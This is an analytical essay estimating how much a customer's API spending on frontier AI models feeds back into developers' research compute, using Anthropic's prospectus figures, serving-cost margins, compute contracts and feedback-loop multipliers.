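Developers describe their own businesses this way. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer writes that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation" (Friar, 2026). Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, while its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Patel in February 2026 that developers don't use all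 their compute for training because without revenue they "couldn't raise money" or buy more compute the next year.

### The steps in the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model AI progress as a network of quantities joined by elasticities. The strength of any loop in the network is the product of the elasticities around it. For the loop through revenue, this is

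strength = elasticity of capability to compute × elasticity of budget to capability × elasticity of compute to budget

Suppose 1% more compute makes models 0.5% more capable, 1% more capability raises the developer's budget by 2%, and a 1% larger budget buys 0.5% more compute. Multiplying the three effects gives 0.5, so a 1% rise in compute leads to a further 0.5% rise after one round of feedback.

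The elasticity of budget to capability measures how much more a developer can spend when its models improve. The budget covers compute, data and researchers, and the money can come from sales or investors. The same model can describe a whole economy, with GDP in place of the budget, but the effect there is hard to see so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that a single AI company is already in a loop where better models increase its budget and the larger budget improves its models.

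The evidence for the three steps is uneven. Scaling studies give a fairly good estimate of how much capability improves with more compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. That is close to the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.

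Cunningham and colleagues' only evidence on how budgets respond to capability is that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and faster at Anthropic. They add that investors' expectations, more than current revenue, largely determine what these companies can spend. They would like to know how the cost of raising money changes when a developer's models improve, but have no estimate. For the last step, they assume that compute grows in proportion to the money coming in, an elasticity of one. This is a reasonable simplification in a model of long-run growth, but it assumes an answer to the question a customer is asking.

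Cunningham and colleagues leave the strength of the revenue loop to future work and expect it to be slower than the loop in which AI helps with AI research. They do roughly estimate the strength of the research loop, which would sustain an acceleration by itself if each extra ECI point made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect of each point to be growing.

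The research loop doesn't need revenue, but it would amplify the effect of research compute that customers pay for. The strengths of the two loops add, so a revenue loop too weak to matter much by itself could still bring the total close to the threshold.

### Adding up the rounds

Let k be the fraction of the original push that comes back after each round. If customers cause a lasting 1% rise in research compute and k is 0.5, the better models pay for another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on. The total, as a multiple of the original push, is

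total = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying the whole series by k gives the same series without the leading 1, so k × total = total − 1. As long as k is below 1, total = 1/(1−k). With k = 0.5 the total is 2, so the loop doubles the effect.

The table also shows how much of the total has arrived after four years if each round takes two years.

| k | Total after every round | Total after four years |
|---|---|---|
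| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.44 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.71 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.85 |

As k nears 1, each round is almost as large as the one before, and small errors in k change the total a lot. Raising k from 0.1 to 0.15 barely changes the total, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. If k is 1, every round adds as much as the first and the total has no limit, and if k is above 1, each round is larger than the one before.

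*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies this last case for the economy as a whole. In its model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity, in which output heads to infinity, within six years. Real quantities hit limits before reaching infinity. Amodei pointed out that compute is growing threefold a year and the economy can't grow that fast, so the size of the economy must eventually cap spending on compute.

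### Why delay matters

Amodei said that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. The developer then has to train a model on the new chips, release it and find customers, so two years per round seems about right, though a developer that can rent spare chips might be quicker. With two-year rounds, a k of 0.9 eventually multiplies the effect by 10, but by only 2.7 in the first four years, compared with 1.75 for a k of 0.5. An estimate of the multiplier over the next few years can therefore be roughly right even if the estimate of k is quite wrong.

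Some rounds may take much longer. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says that loops outside AI software research could take five to 20 years to transform the world, compared with perhaps a few months for the software loop.

The industry's growth also matters, because k compares percentages, not dollars. The earlier customer adds $200,000 to total research spending of $20 billion, or one part in 100,000. If total spending doubles every year, it will be $80 billion two years later. For k to be 0.5, the better models would have to bring in an extra $400,000 of research spending that year, twice what the customer added. If they brought in $100,000, half of what the customer added, k would be only 0.125.

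### Revenue as a signal to investors

Investors may add more capital than the revenue provides, because they treat sales as evidence of what AI will earn later. You and Bye count investment motivated by revenue as part of the loop, and Friar writes that OpenAI commits capital in stages "against real demand signals". If strong sales this quarter persuade investors to double their forecast for 2030, the new capital could easily exceed the quarter's sales, which is why Dickens's model multiplies revenue by a valuation ratio. But investors respond mainly to surprises. When Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to 45%, prediction markets implied that the company's value had fallen by only about 4%, and Mowshowitz thinks the drop was small because people already knew its models had been having problems. If investors' forecasts already included an application's bill, they would learn nothing new from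 it. Pass-through already includes any capital the bill does attract, so a separate investor factor would count that capital twice.

### How strong the loop looks, and how strong it may be

Growth figures seem to support a very strong loop. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, finds that the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Since ten times the compute also adds about 15 points, it seems to bring ten times the revenue. If developers spent a constant share of revenue on compute, they could then buy ten times the compute again, so k would be about 1 and the multiplier infinite. OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025 give almost the same result, since its compute and revenue both grew about tenfold.

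An infinite multiplier is a good reason to distrust the method. Any two quantities that grow exponentially will have a steady relationship on a chart, whether or not one causes the other. If investors had agreed in 2023 to triple OpenAI's compute every year regardless of its sales, the models would have improved, more people would have paid for them, and revenue might well have tripled each year too. The chart would look the same even though customers' payments had bought none of the chips. Friar also reads OpenAI's figures as showing that compute limited revenue.

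Revenue rises after models improve, but that isn't evidence that one more customer leads to better models. Better evidence would be a developer changing its compute orders after its revenue changed for a reason unrelated to model quality, such as a large customer leaving after a merger.

Better models probably also explain less of the revenue growth than the tenfold figure implies. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its fit leaves out other causes, including changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that developers use to serve customers. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow, as more people adopted the existing ones. If better models account for only half of revenue growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, k falls from 1 to about 0.5.

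Compute orders may not keep up with revenue either. Early in 2026, Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, its revenue would have reached $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic couldn't buy compute on that assumption, because it would go bankrupt if revenue reached $800 billion instead. It planned for a lower figure and accepted the risk of being unable to serve some customers. If a 1% rise in revenue raises research compute by 0.5%, k falls again, to 0.25, and the multiplier is 1.33.

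Both halvings are guesses, but a multiplier between 1 and 2 for the revenue loop alone seems much easier to defend than 5 or 10. Including the AI research loop raises the multiplier. If the research loop has the strength of 0.56 implied by Anthropic's engineers, the two loops together would have a k of 0.81 and a multiplier of about 5. If AI has made researchers only twice as productive, which is the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by the evaluation group METR, the research loop has a strength of about 0.28 and the combined multiplier is about 2. The increase comes from AI doing research, so it would apply equally to compute that investors paid for.

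### From the industry to one application

A loop measured on one developer can look stronger than the loop for the whole frontier, because a better model takes customers from rivals. If an improved Claude brings Anthropic another $10 billion and $6 billion of that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, their combined revenue rises by only $4 billion. Some of the extra compute Anthropic can buy is compute that OpenAI can no longer afford. You and Bye combine the two companies' revenue because Anthropic's growth partly reflects its overtaking OpenAI.

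Builders as a group are part of the loop. Many customers pay for better models through applications, so if every builder stopped, improving the models would bring in less money and k would be lower. If only one builder stopped, k might not fall much, because that builder's customers could move to another application.

The loop can multiply only the money that reaches research. If an extra dollar of revenue doesn't change a developer's research budget, the effect is zero even with a multiplier of 10. A weak response also lowers k, because every later round has to turn revenue into research compute again. If a 1% rise in revenue raises research compute by 1%, and k is 0.5, research compute eventually rises by 2%. If the same rise in revenue raises research compute by only 0.2%, k drops to 0.1 and the eventual rise is about 0.22%. A response one-fifth as strong thus produces one-ninth of the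 final effect. A builder who doubts that extra revenue changes research budgets should also expect the loop to add little.

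## How much of an API dollar is left after serving the customer

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026 and amended a week later, gives a fairly good idea of how much of an API payment goes toward serving the customer. OpenAI's costs are much less certain.

### Sales through cloud companies

A builder who uses Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud pays Amazon, which keeps a fee and passes on the rest. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts its own cloud sales after subtracting the cloud company's share. Anthropic records the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO,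 Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

The table shows the same sale booked both ways. In this made-up example, the customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $10, and serving the requests costs $20.

| | Gross booking | Net booking |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue recorded | $100 | $90 |
| Cloud company's fee, recorded as a cost | $10 | none |
| Serving cost | $20 | $20 |
| Money left | $70 | $70 |
| Margin after serving cost alone | 80% | 78% |

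The developer keeps $70 either way, but gross booking makes its revenue look 11% larger. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures therefore can't be compared without a correction, which outsiders can't calculate exactly because Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each cloud partner. If these partners took a 10% fee on 40% of sales, they would have kept about $680 million of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion.

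A builder who buys API access through a cloud company should also subtract that company's fee from the bill, because a serving cost calculated from the developer's compute expense doesn't include it. Google, however, trains frontier models itself and might spend some of its fee on them.

### Anthropic's revenue and compute bill

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.286 billion of revenue and $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is $1.82 of revenue for each dollar of compute, up from 50 cents a year earlier.

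Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the figure was still just under 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and reached $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, puts it at $1.72 in the third quarter. The compute expense for the first two quarters in this table is calculated from the half-year total and the second-quarter ratio.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
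|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $0.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. It wrote in its amended prospectus that this "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year commitments, as quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If Anthropic had spent the same share of revenue on compute as in the second quarter, it would have spent $8.15 billion, which is $1.71 billion less than it did. As a rough estimate, if the price of short-term compute explained the whole difference, and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter,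 short-term compute would have cost about 50% more than multi-year compute.

Other things also changed between the two quarters. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic may also have expanded its research. So 50% is only a plausible estimate of the premium, but no better one is available.

### Why the ratio is not a gross margin

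A gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. In the third quarter, compute took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, but that spending also covered research, so the remaining 42 cents isn't what was left after serving customers. Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that the figures include the cost of training new models, and Sacra warns that the ratio of compute to revenue doesn't establish a gross margin.

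Suppose a developer has $100 of revenue and spends $20 on compute to serve customers and $30 on compute for research. Its revenue per dollar of compute is $2. If it doubles its research spending to $60, the ratio drops to $1.25, but serving customers still takes 20 cents of each dollar of revenue and leaves 80. A falling ratio can therefore mean that the developer is spending more on research, but someone who mistook the ratio for a gross margin would think that less of each dollar was left after serving customers.

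The ratio still gives a lower limit on the average, because 52 cents of each dollar would have been left even if all of Anthropic's compute in the second quarter had gone to customers. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's gross margin in that quarter was about 44%. This looks too low, since it is less than what was left after Anthropic paid for all its compute, including research. It could be right only if serving customers involves large costs other than compute.

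### What serving costs Anthropic

Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.945 billion first-half compute bill went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A third of the bill is $2.98 billion, or 18 cents per dollar of revenue, so on average at least 82 cents were left after paying for that compute.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and the AI industry, gets a similar result. Its analysts put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 85% in a discussion of the company's prospectus (reported by 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*). At that margin, serving would have cost $2.4 billion in the first half, or 27% of the compute bill, which fits Downing's "less than a third". Palazzolo also uses the 85% figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. SemiAnalysis, Downing and Palazzolo all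 start from the same prospectus, so their agreement mainly shows that they read it the same way.

The SemiAnalysis analysts also mentioned a compute margin of 41% and an incremental gross margin of nearly 90%, and 许 cautions that the three margins are not interchangeable. The 41% is close to the 45% that Anthropic had left in the first half after paying for all its compute, including research. An incremental gross margin is the share of added revenue left after subtracting the added serving cost. For example, if a developer's revenue rises from $10 billion to $20 billion while its serving cost rises from $2 billion to $3 billion, it keeps 90% of the added revenue, though its gross margin on all revenue is 85%. The incremental margin is closer to what a builder needs to know, although it covers all the growth in a period, not one extra customer.

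These margins are recent and may not last. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of inference capacity rose from about $16 million in 2025 to more than $60 million. At an 85% margin, a megawatt that brings in $60 million costs $9 million to run. If it cost the same in 2025, only 44 cents of each dollar was left after serving the customer. Even year-old estimates of the share of revenue spent on serving are therefore a poor guide to the current share.

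Competition could push the margin down again. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models from many developers. Developers rarely change the posted price of an existing model, so the margin on that model should widen as serving gets cheaper. But a frontier model loses half its share of the marketplace's revenue within about 12 weeks, mostly to newer models from rivals. The price of a given level of quality falls by about 70% a year because new models offer more for the money. A developer therefore has to keep cutting its serving costs to hold its margin steady.

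The average margin across all customers may also differ from the margin on a particular application. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5.5 and $10 for Fable 5.1, and the two may have different margins. Discounts also reduce what is left. If serving costs 15% of the list price, a customer who pays full price leaves 85 cents of each dollar, while one who pays half price leaves 70 cents.

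### The 75% margin and OpenAI

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis bought every subscription plan that Anthropic and OpenAI sell and ran long coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that a $200 monthly Claude plan allowed about $8,000 of use at API prices, and a $200 ChatGPT plan about $14,000. Many people had thought the maximum was around $2,000.

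SemiAnalysis also calculated how much of the allowance a subscriber could use before the developer lost money. For the $200 plans, this was 10% of $8,000 at Anthropic and 5.7% of $14,000 at OpenAI, or about $800 in both cases. So SemiAnalysis assumed that $800 worth of tokens costs $200 to serve, which is 25% of the API price and leaves a 75% margin. The test is not evidence for that margin, because it only measured how much the plans allow.

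SemiAnalysis used the same margin for Anthropic and OpenAI, but there is less to check it against for OpenAI, which had filed its prospectus confidentially, according to PitchBook. Sacra describes OpenAI as aggressively cutting its API prices to compete for developers, and some SemiAnalysis analysts thought it might have to compete on price for a long time if it didn't regain the lead in quality. If serving takes 25% of the price and an AI company then cuts the price by a third without lowering its costs, serving takes 37.5% of the new price and leaves 62.5 cents per dollar. OpenAI may have lowered its costs enough to avoid this, but a dollar spent on its API probably leaves somewhat less than a dollar spent on Anthropic's.

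### Why a subscription dollar is different

An API customer's bill rises with use, so the share left after serving them stays about the same. A subscriber's fee is fixed, so less of it is left the more they use. This table shows how much of a $200 subscription is left if serving costs 25% of the API price.

| Monthly use at API prices | Serving cost | Left from the $200 fee | Left per dollar paid |
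|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $25 | $175 | $0.88 |
| $800 | $200 | $0 | $0 |
| $2,000 | $500 | −$300 | −$1.50 |
| $8,000 | $2,000 | −$1,800 | −$9.00 |
| $14,000 | $3,500 | −$3,300 | −$16.50 |

Willison, the programmer, paid $200 a month for two plans and used about $2,180 worth of tokens. Those tokens would have cost the developers about $545 to serve, so they would have lost about $345 that month. Most subscribers use far less than programmers who run coding agents all day, so the plans can still be profitable overall.

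An API dollar may leave more than 85 cents, because Anthropic's 85% margin also covers subscriptions, which may leave less. According to Sacra, subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers who pay by usage brought in the other 79%. If subscriptions left only 60 cents per dollar, usage-based sales would have to leave about 92 cents for the two to average 85.

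The difference also matters when an application draws people away from subscriptions. Suppose a heavy user cancels a $200-a-month plan and does the same work through an application, where it costs $2,000 a month at API prices. The developer's revenue rises by $1,800 and its serving cost doesn't change, so the whole $1,800 is left. If the user had done only $100 worth of work a month, the developer would lose $100 of revenue.

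### Idle chips and full chips

The cost of serving one more customer depends on whether the developer has spare chips. Tully counts seven of Anthropic's compute contracts, worth a total of $630 billion, and Anthropic has to pay for 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. When some capacity is idle, serving another request costs little more than the electricity. If the average serving cost is 20 cents per dollar of revenue and electricity makes up a tenth of that, an extra dollar of requests costs 2 cents to serve and leaves 98 cents.

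This can happen at night, or for a while after a new data centre opens. It is a poor guide to the cost of serving an application that will run for years, because the developer will count the application's use when deciding how many chips to order next. The developer then still pays the full cost of serving the application, but later.

When all the chips are busy, the developer has to rent more at short notice, turn away other customers, or take chips from its researchers. Anthropic seems to have been in this position in the third quarter, when short-term commitments made up about half of its compute expense. If short-term compute costs 50% more, an average serving cost of 15 to 25 cents per API dollar rises to about 23 to 38 cents for the extra customer, which would leave 62 to 77 cents.

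Anthropic's quarterly accounts give another estimate. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute expense by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents per extra dollar of revenue. If all the added compute served customers, 20 cents of each extra dollar was left, but this counts any added research compute as a cost of serving. If a third of the added compute served customers, which is roughly the upper limit of Downing's estimate for the first half of the year, serving cost 27 cents and left 73.

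In the previous quarter, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute spending by $2.2 billion. By the same calculation, a third of the added compute comes to 11 cents per extra dollar of revenue, which leaves 89 cents, close to SemiAnalysis's incremental margin of nearly 90%. The drop from 89 cents to 73 in one quarter probably reflects the chip shortage more than a change in what customers asked for, though an increase in research would produce the same pattern.

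### A range for the share left

A reasonable middle value for the share left after serving is 75%. Anthropic's average of 85% seems too high for an extra customer while the company is renting expensive short-term compute, and the third-quarter figures suggest about 73%. OpenAI's price cuts and the fees that cloud companies keep are also reasons to go below 85%. SemiAnalysis also assumed 75%, but its assumption is weaker evidence than Anthropic's accounts.

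The high value is 0.9, which matches the incremental margin and the growth between the first and second quarters. It would suit an application that buys directly from Anthropic at list prices when compute is plentiful. A share of 0.98 is possible while chips are idle, but this wouldn't last because the industry keeps running short of chips.

The low value is roughly 0.5. With the 50% premium for short-term compute, SemiAnalysis's serving cost of 25 cents rises to about 38 cents, and a cloud company's fee of 10 cents would leave 52 cents. The share could be lower for a customer with a deep discount. For the typical API dollar, a share of 0.2 would require nearly all of Anthropic's new compute to have gone to customers, which seems unlikely given how little of its first-half compute went to them.

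On $1 million of net spending, the developer would have between $500,000 and $900,000 left after serving, with $750,000 as the middle estimate.

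## Whether extra revenue becomes extra research compute

A $1 million API bill leaves the developer with roughly $750,000 after the cost of serving the customer. The effect on research compute depends on why the developer doesn't already have more of it. The developer may be short of money, it may have the money but be unable to find spare chips or a data centre with enough electricity to run them, or it may have decided that it has enough research compute for now. Pass-through, the extra spending on research compute per dollar left after serving, differs a lot between these situations, and OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be in different ones.

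### When the developer is short of money

A developer that would buy more chips if it could afford them will probably spend part of an extra dollar on research compute and the rest on staff and other costs. Its existing budget gives a rough idea of the split. Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last row of this table is calculated from the others.

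| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Serving compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Research compute as a share of all costs except serving | 59% | 51% | 60% |

If these companies divided an extra dollar the way they divided the rest of their money, pass-through would be between 0.5 and 0.6. The Anthropic column relies on press reports from December 2025, but its figure of $6.8 billion for compute spending that year is fairly close to the figure of about $7.3 billion implied by Anthropic's later accounts.

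Pass-through is higher if revenue attracts outside capital. If each dollar left after serving costs brings in another dollar from investors, and the developer spends half of both on research compute, pass-through is 1. In 2025, Anthropic had about $1.8 billion left after serving costs and spent $4.1 billion on research compute, an average of $2.30 per dollar. That average mostly reflects how much investors were paying for research, which might have been the same if Anthropic's revenue had been 1% lower.

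OpenAI seems closest to being short of money. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, and paid close to half of that $34 billion to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would triple its compute spending to $50 billion in 2026. That is more than the $35 billion of revenue it expected for the year, and by December it was having trouble raising another $20 billion. Extra revenue could well decide whether OpenAI keeps some of its planned compute, so a pass-through of 0.5 to 1 seems reasonable.

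### When chips and power are scarce

If suppliers have no compute left to rent out, extra revenue can't buy more research compute until more capacity opens. But a developer willing to pay more can usually find some, as Anthropic did when it bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) both take this figure from the amended prospectus, in which Anthropic gives the purchases as one of the two main reasons for its operating loss. This compute was expensive. If the premium was about 50%, a dollar bought only as much computing as 67 cents would have bought under a multi-year contract.

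The supply of chips is more or less fixed over a few months, so one developer's purchase leaves fewer for everyone else. The purchase adds compute to frontier research if the chips would otherwise have run a video recommendation system, but it may add none if a rival would have used them to train its own model.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's working AI chips had computing capacity equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. By the same measure, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind probably had slightly under half of the roughly 4 million that Google was running. Meta owned about 2.3 million, some of them not yet installed, and its frontier lab may have had half. These five developers therefore used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI considers these estimates more tentative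 than its usual data.

Suppose Anthropic rents 100 more chips, and they come from all other users in proportion to how many each one has. About 35 would come from the other four frontier developers. If they would have used two thirds of those chips for research, they lose about 23 research chips. If Anthropic uses all 100 of its new chips for research, the five developers together gain about 77 research chips, and they gain fewer if Anthropic uses some for other work.

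Frontier developers may compete with each other more than this suggests, because they want the newest chips in very large clusters. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, for example, covers part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, or nearly half of xAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic's customers helped pay for this deal, but it moved chips from one frontier developer to another.

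Over a few years, higher prices should lead the industry to build more compute. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably caused, and the largest cloud companies are raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. But OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually have less compute to take from other users. If their combined share of the world's compute started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, extra revenue could increase research compute at the frontier only if more chips were made or if chips were moved from serving users to research.

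Some limits on compute are outside the developer's control, and a customer's payment today doesn't remove them. Yicai's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's contracts take effect only if a partner obtains financing, finishes a facility or gets regulatory approval. Anthropic warns that if lenders become more cautious, some of the contracted capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more.

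### When the developer already has plenty of cash

Anthropic's cash and short-term investments grew from $122 billion at the end of June, according to Tully, to $132 billion at the end of September, according to Sacra. They grew by about $10 billion even while it was renting expensive compute at short notice. At the third quarter's rate of spending, $132 billion would cover its compute bill for more than three years. Its stock market listing in November raised over $100 billion more.

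This makes the short-term purchases weaker evidence for a strong link between revenue and compute. They show that money buys compute, but Anthropic could have paid for twice as much out of its savings and either chose not to or couldn't find it. One more customer paying $1 million a year would probably not have changed that. In the short run, Anthropic may save most of each extra dollar it earns.

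The exception would be if Anthropic ties its spending to its revenue. It might do this to protect its profit margin, which companies selling shares to the public often care about. Anthropic reports an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and donations. If it keeps this margin at 15%, its level in the third quarter, it can spend 85 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. If 25 cents goes on serving and 59% of the remaining 60 cents goes on research compute, as in the 2025 budget, research compute gets about 35 of the 75 cents left after serving, a pass-through of 0.47. If Anthropic instead fixes its research budget in advance and lets its profit vary, pass-through is zero for that year.

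It isn't clear which is closer to the truth. The margin fell from 19% to 15% in one quarter, largely because of the short-term compute, so Anthropic doesn't seem to hold it very steady.

### What Anthropic owes under its contracts

Anthropic's contracts run for many years, and the published totals differ because they count different things and because Anthropic kept signing more.

| Total | Reported in 2026 | What it covers |
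|---|---|---|
| $630 billion | October 27 | Seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment leases |
| About $800 billion | October 28 | Apparently all cloud purchases, plus signed leases that had not started |
| $895 billion | November 2 | Purchase commitments and leases as of and after September 30 |
| $901 billion | November 10 | The same, updated |

Tully's total is $630 billion, and Mowshowitz's is $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud purchases. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives $321.4 billion for leases that had been signed but had not begun by June 30. These add up to about $796 billion, which is probably where the $800 billion comes from. The two totals are consistent if the larger one includes contracts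 outside Tully's seven.

Tully's figure of 70% non-cancellable applies to the $630 billion, so Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion. The proportion looks similar for the later total of $895 billion. Yicai reports that $213.8 billion of that comes with termination rights or unmet conditions, which leaves 76% without them.

These contracts weaken the link between revenue and research compute for the next year or two, because much of the capacity will arrive regardless of what any one customer does. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. It pays as they deliver the capacity, so most of the payments are years away.

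But Anthropic needs future revenue to pay for them. Kahn quotes its statement that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to do so. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

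As a rough calculation, if Anthropic's revenue stayed at October's annual rate of $81 billion until the end of 2030, it would take in about $344 billion over those four and a quarter years. If its costs other than compute stayed at the third quarter's level, excluding the donations, it would spend about $96 billion on these costs. With the roughly $232 billion in cash it had after the listing, it could pay the $451.6 billion and have a little under $30 billion left. If revenue were 10% lower, Anthropic would run out of money before the end of 2030.

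Anthropic can probably honour its existing contracts without any revenue growth, but doing so would use most of its cash, so it couldn't safely sign many more. An extra dollar of lasting revenue lets Anthropic sign for somewhat more compute in later years, even if this year's research budget doesn't change.

The size of this effect depends on how Anthropic forecasts its revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Suppose a customer will probably spend $1 million a year, but only $300,000 in a bad year for AI. A cautious planner would count on the $300,000. Steady customers, such as a hospital that uses a model for its records, should therefore affect compute orders more than customers who would leave in a downturn.

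### Where research compute goes

Even if the extra money reaches research, little of it may go towards the training run that produces the next model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on research compute at three companies.

| | Research compute over about a year | Share spent on final training runs |
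|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu matched it to models released about three months later, to allow for the time between training and release. They then estimated the cost of each final run from the amount of arithmetic it took:

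cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For example, a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $22 million.

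The estimates have wide margins of error because Denain and Wu had to assume the utilisation, the price and some of the models' sizes. One video model, Hailuo 02, made up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though this is too low because the research total still includes work on Hailuo. It still seems safe to conclude that final runs were a minority of research compute at all three companies.

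Counting only final runs as research compute would overstate a customer's effect about tenfold. If a customer had added $300,000 to OpenAI's research compute in 2024, that would have been 0.006% of the $5 billion total, but 0.06% of the roughly $500 million spent on final runs.

The split also makes it more plausible that small sums matter. A developer can't easily make its final run $300,000 bigger, but it can run a few more experiments. Researchers who don't have enough compute to test all their ideas will use whatever extra capacity they get, so a customer's API spending can have a small effect without triggering a large chip order.

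### Total research compute in 2026

The chain divides the extra research spending by total research spending, which nobody publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed enough for a reasonable estimate, but the figures for Google, Meta and xAI are much closer to guesses.

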